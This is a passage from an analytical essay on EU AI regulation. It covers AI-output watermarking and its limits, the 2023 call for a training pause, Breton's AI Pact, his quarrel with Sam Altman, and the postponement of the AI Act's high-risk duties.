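Axios also pointed to a drawback. If a press officer writes a statement and asks Claude only to tidy or translate it, the document may still carry an AI watermark. The Act exempts standard editing from the duty to mark, which may cover the tidying, but the exemption does not forbid providers from marking the text anyway. Such a watermark is therefore evidence that the text passed through Claude, not that Claude came up with it.

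### Whether markings survive and labels help

The Joint Research Centre found in its 2024 review of the research that metadata is easy to read but also easy to remove with ordinary tools, and that chatbots usually return plain text, which cannot store it. Watermarks last better, but editing can damage them, and researchers had shown that people can remove them deliberately. A provider can also keep a database of fingerprints, short codes computed from the content of each output, but small changes to the content can alter the code and prevent a match. Detection software, which needs no marking, too often mistook human work for AI work.

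The review concluded that none of these techniques was good enough across text, audio, images and video, and recommended combining them. It also warned that deleting one line of code can be enough to remove the marking step from an open-source model. The review is two years old and contains no new experiments, so it is weak evidence of how well the watermarks of late 2026 perform.

Some of the difficulty with text is mathematical, and newer models cannot avoid it. In one well-known method, the chatbot uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves and slightly favours one of them. About 50% of the words in a human text will come from the favoured half. If the figure for the chatbot is 70%, a 200-word passage will contain about 140 favoured words instead of 100. A human text would reach 140 by chance less than once in ten million passages. If an editor rewrites half of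 the chatbot's words, the expected number falls to 120. Human texts reach 120 about once in 350 passages, so a checker that used this threshold would wrongly flag almost 3,000 human texts in every million. These percentages are only illustrative, and Anthropic's method may be different, but any watermark based on word choice becomes harder to detect when the text is short or heavily edited.

Lisinska and Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argued in July 2024 that lawmakers had rushed. A more robust watermark usually changes the content more, which can lower its quality, and one company's software may not be able to read another's watermark. They quoted an unnamed Commission official who expected that "over time the technology will mature". They wanted the AI Office to enforce the duty only for types of media where watermarks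 were provably secure. That standard seems too strict, because a marking that a determined forger can remove will still identify the output of the many people who never try to remove it. The words "technically feasible" also protect providers from having to do the impossible, though they leave the public with less than Breton's speech suggested.

The timing supports part of their criticism. The Commission ordered three studies on marking text, audio, and images and video to inform the code, and published them on 8 May 2026 (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026). Fritz completed the manuscript of *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (2026) in October 2025, more than a year after the Act entered into force.

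Readers may also draw the wrong conclusions from visible labels. The Commission said in June 2026 that its transparency rules reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation", and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now responsible, said that "transparency is how we protect trust". Neither cited an experiment. A label identifies a picture as AI-generated but doesn't show whether it is accurate. Readers of the flood report might dismiss the labelled image even if the main street really was under water. They might also trust unlabelled pictures elsewhere more because they expect fakes to carry a notice, although people determined to deceive them are the least likely to add one.

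## Binding law, a voluntary pact or a pause

By the spring of 2023 millions of people were using ChatGPT, and the AI Act was still more than two years from applying. Three proposals addressed the time in between: halt the development of more powerful systems, agree on voluntary rules, or finish the law quickly and accept the wait. Breton rejected a halt, proposed the voluntary rules and kept pressing for the law.

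### The call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit where Risto Uuk works, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted the pause used to develop shared safety rules and speed up regulation.

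Breton argued against a pause twice in June, without naming the letter. According to the European Parliament's record, he told members on 13 June that the point was not to pause, "comme on peut l'entendre ici ou là" (as one hears here and there), but to act with political responsibility and set up a clear framework. Five days later, in *Artificial intelligence*, a statement based on an interview with the newspaper Le Parisien, Breton (2023) wrote that "now is not the time to press the pause button".

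In the statement, Breton argued that regulating quickly serves both safety and innovation. Most uses of AI carry no risk, he wrote, but some do, such as social scoring, and others need safeguards, such as software that interprets X-rays. Clear rules would limit the danger by banning the first group and requiring certification for the second. They would also give start-ups "legal certainty", a phrase he used five times in a short text, presumably because companies invest more readily when they know what the law will allow.

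Breton compared AI to the car. People first discovered the freedom it gave them, "then accidents prompted society to regulate", and today a new car model needs approval before it goes on the road. The comparison supports his case in one respect, since countries kept making cars while they wrote traffic laws. But waiting for accidents is tolerable only if each one is small enough to learn from, and the letter's signatories doubted that accidents with much more powerful AI would be. Approving a car also depends on engineers knowing how to test it. For ChatGPT, Breton mentioned only "transparency obligations" and no test, four days after Parliament had voted to make developers test their foundation models.

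Breton also disagreed with the signatories about the source of the danger, which he saw in particular uses of AI and they saw in the systems themselves. If developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do, a list of risky uses will probably miss some. Benifei took Breton's side in the June debate, saying that Parliament was responding to existing risks, not futuristic ones. Existing risks were easier to document in 2023. The final Act nevertheless went some way towards the signatories' position by adding duties for models with systemic risk.

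The letter asked for both regulation and a pause, though Breton presented them as opposites, and negotiators could have kept working during a halt in training. A better objection would have been that the pause was too short to cover the gap in the law. A six-month pause starting in late March 2023 would have ended that September, almost two years before the Act's duties for model makers applied, though it might have given researchers time to work on safety.

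The claim about start-ups is harder to judge. Voss said in the same debate that complying with the EU's digital laws was expensive for small firms, and he asked for more exemptions. A clear rule can still cost too much, and few of the start-ups in appliedAI's survey had expected the Act to help them. But the think tank Bruegel thinks EU regulation is probably not the main cause of Europe's weak AI markets. It reports that companies see uncertainty, lack of skills, access to finance and differences between countries as greater barriers to investment than regulation. A single EU regulation can at least reduce the differences between countries, which gives Breton some support.

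The idea of slowing down returned in September 2026, this time from the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of the most powerful systems. Altman and Musk backed him, but Loupia (2026) pointed out in *Les patrons de l'IA veulent ralentir la course* that none of the three had explained how it would work. Within days Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president and formerly Breton's superior, also supported a slowdown and proposed bringing the main laboratories together (Rahmoune, *IA : Ursula von der Leyen soutient à son tour le ralentissement*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament were divided. Sceptics noted that most large developers are based outside Europe (Euronews, *L'UE peut-elle vraiment freiner l'IA malgré la promesse de von der Leyen ?*, 2026). Most were also based outside Europe in 2023, so a European pause then would have had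 little effect on American laboratories.

### The AI Pact

Breton met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 24 May 2023 and announced that they would work with other developers on a voluntary "AI Pact". He said the Act would apply at the end of 2025 at the earliest and that Europe could not wait that long. That day he gave the example of labelling AI-generated images, which companies could have started doing at once.

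By June the plan had become more modest. Breton told Parliament that the pact would prepare companies for the Act as soon as the co-legislators had adopted it, and that it was not meant to anticipate their deliberations. In the statement of 18 June he wrote that it would "inform and raise awareness" and be "fully aligned with the final text". Since there was no final text yet, he could hardly use the pact to ask companies for anything specific. He had good reason to be careful, because settling rules with Google while Parliament was still debating them would have bypassed Parliament.

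Benifei supported the pact and said such preparations were useful as long as nobody thought they could replace the binding rules. Tudorache added that "hoping that companies will self-regulate is not enough". The threat to replace the law came in November from the French, German and Italian governments, not from the pact.

The first companies signed the pact's pledges on 25 September 2024, as the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced, sixteen months after the meeting with Pichai and eight weeks after the Act had entered into force. For most of the period Breton had wanted the pact to cover, companies had no pledges to sign. He had resigned nine days before the signing.

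According to the European Commission's page on the pact, each signatory makes three core pledges, which are to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI, to identify systems that will probably count as high-risk, and to teach its staff about AI. More than half of the signatories promised more, such as human oversight or the labelling of deepfakes. None of the pledges is legally binding. The CV-screening firm could keep the three core pledges without ever checking whether its tool ranks women lower than men, and OpenAI could keep them without changing ChatGPT.

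OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the pact's 115 first signatories, according to Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*. Meta, whose president of global affairs had declared support for the pact's objectives in June 2023, did not sign but said it might join later. Apple and Mistral did not sign either, which Eunews (2024) took as a bad sign for the effectiveness of European standards. The Commission answered that the pact was voluntary and helped companies plan work they would have to do anyway. That is fair, since Meta must obey the Act whether or not it signs, but it also means the pact offered little beyond an early start.

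By July 2026 more than 230 companies had signed the pact, including Porsche, IKEA and Brittany Ferries. Most use AI or build products with it and do not train large models. Meta, Apple, Mistral and Anthropic were still not on the Commission's list.

The Commission invited the signatories to report on their progress in December 2025. It says they "reached multiple milestones" and offers a video of testimonials, but does not say how many pledges they kept. Even a full count would not show whether the pact made a difference, because a large company with a legal department would probably have looked for its high-risk systems anyway.

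### The quarrel with Sam Altman

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in London on a tour of Europe the day Breton met Pichai. He said there that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". Perrigo (2023) first reported the remark for TIME in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*. Altman also told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back".

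Breton replied on Twitter the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" by claiming that a clear framework was holding up generative AI in Europe, AFP reported. He told Reuters that the rules protected citizens and that "this cannot be bargained". On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

"Blackmail" was a harsh word for what Altman had said. A company that cannot meet a legal requirement has to stop selling, and he had promised to try to comply first. He had also spent months urging lawmakers around the world to regulate AI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023). DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reported that he said in Munich, also on 24 May, that regulators should usually wait and see but that AI was an area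 "where we should be proactive". Still, he was speaking three weeks before Parliament's vote and openly expected a softer text, so Breton had some reason to take his words as a threat.

Altman's explanation was that "there are technical limits to what's possible". ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations* (2023) links OpenAI's concern to two proposals, a "high risk" label for models such as GPT-4 and the disclosure of copyrighted training material. The point about the label is imprecise, since Parliament's committees had by then given foundation models separate duties, though these were demanding too. Altman had a real case on copyright, because nobody keeps a register of who owns the text on billions of web pages, and OpenAI could hardly have identified accurately which of its training material was protected.

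Negotiators later eased both points, though providers of the most capable models must still test them. OpenAI has signed the code of practice for general-purpose models and still operates in Europe, so such duties were not in themselves impossible to meet.

Breton and Altman also disagreed less than their exchange suggested. Altman objected to Parliament's duties for foundation models, which Breton never publicly championed, and OpenAI was not worried about the transparency Breton wanted from ChatGPT. When they met in San Francisco on 23 June, Altman praised the EU's "foresight" and told Breton that OpenAI looked forward to "offering a European service in compliance" (Gulf News, *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI*, 2023). Breton tweeted that their talks would continue, "notably on watermarking" (reproduced in The Decoder, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI CEO Sam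 Altman support EU*, 2023), but the meeting produced no verifiable commitment.

Breton discussed lobbying again on 15 April 2026, when he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 26* (2026) records that he named Microsoft and OpenAI as companies whose role "everyone knows". Asked who had lobbied for Mistral, he said several people had, but he no longer remembered their names. He called lobbying normal while the Commission is consulting and Parliament is preparing its amendments, but said it must stop once the trilogues begin. Altman had spoken before that cutoff, because the trilogues on the AI Act began only after Parliament's vote in June 2023.

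### Breton on the delay of the Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. It cited slow preparation by member states, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that under the proposals someone could be denied a loan because of a biased model without knowing it.

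Breton had defended the EU's digital laws that same month in a Guardian article, *The world's digital empires are jostling for power*, calling them "the most advanced digital legal framework in the world". Solutions Magazine's *Why break the most successful legal framework in the world?* (2025) quotes his appeal not to dismantle them "just a few months after they come into force".

He went further at the French inquiry, saying he had never seen anyone reopen laws so soon after years of parliamentary work, before their first effects could be measured. He called the plan "plus idéologique que fonctionnelle" (more ideological than practical). He did suggest one amendment himself, to set time limits for investigations under the Digital Services Act. He is hardly a neutral witness, since he had proposed these laws and the United States had barred him from entry in December 2025, which he linked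 to his work on them.

The delay had a practical reason that he did not mention at the hearing. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by an industry association, argued in February that companies could not realistically comply by August because the technical standards would not be ready, guidance was still missing, and several countries were still setting up their enforcement authorities. An industry association has an interest in delay, but anyone can check these claims. They also expose a weakness in Breton's argument of June 2023. Lawmakers can pass a general rule quickly, but it gives a start-up little legal certainty until someone has worked out what it requires in practice.

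Postponement also makes the law less certain. Breton told the inquiry that companies had made lasting changes to their practices because of the new laws. A firm that spent money to be ready for August 2026 has gained nothing over a competitor that waited, and may reasonably wait next time.

Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which considers the Act's high-risk rules excessive, complained that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time". Breton wrote in mid-2023 that "we have no time to lose", but the CV-screening firm now has until December 2027 to meet its duties.
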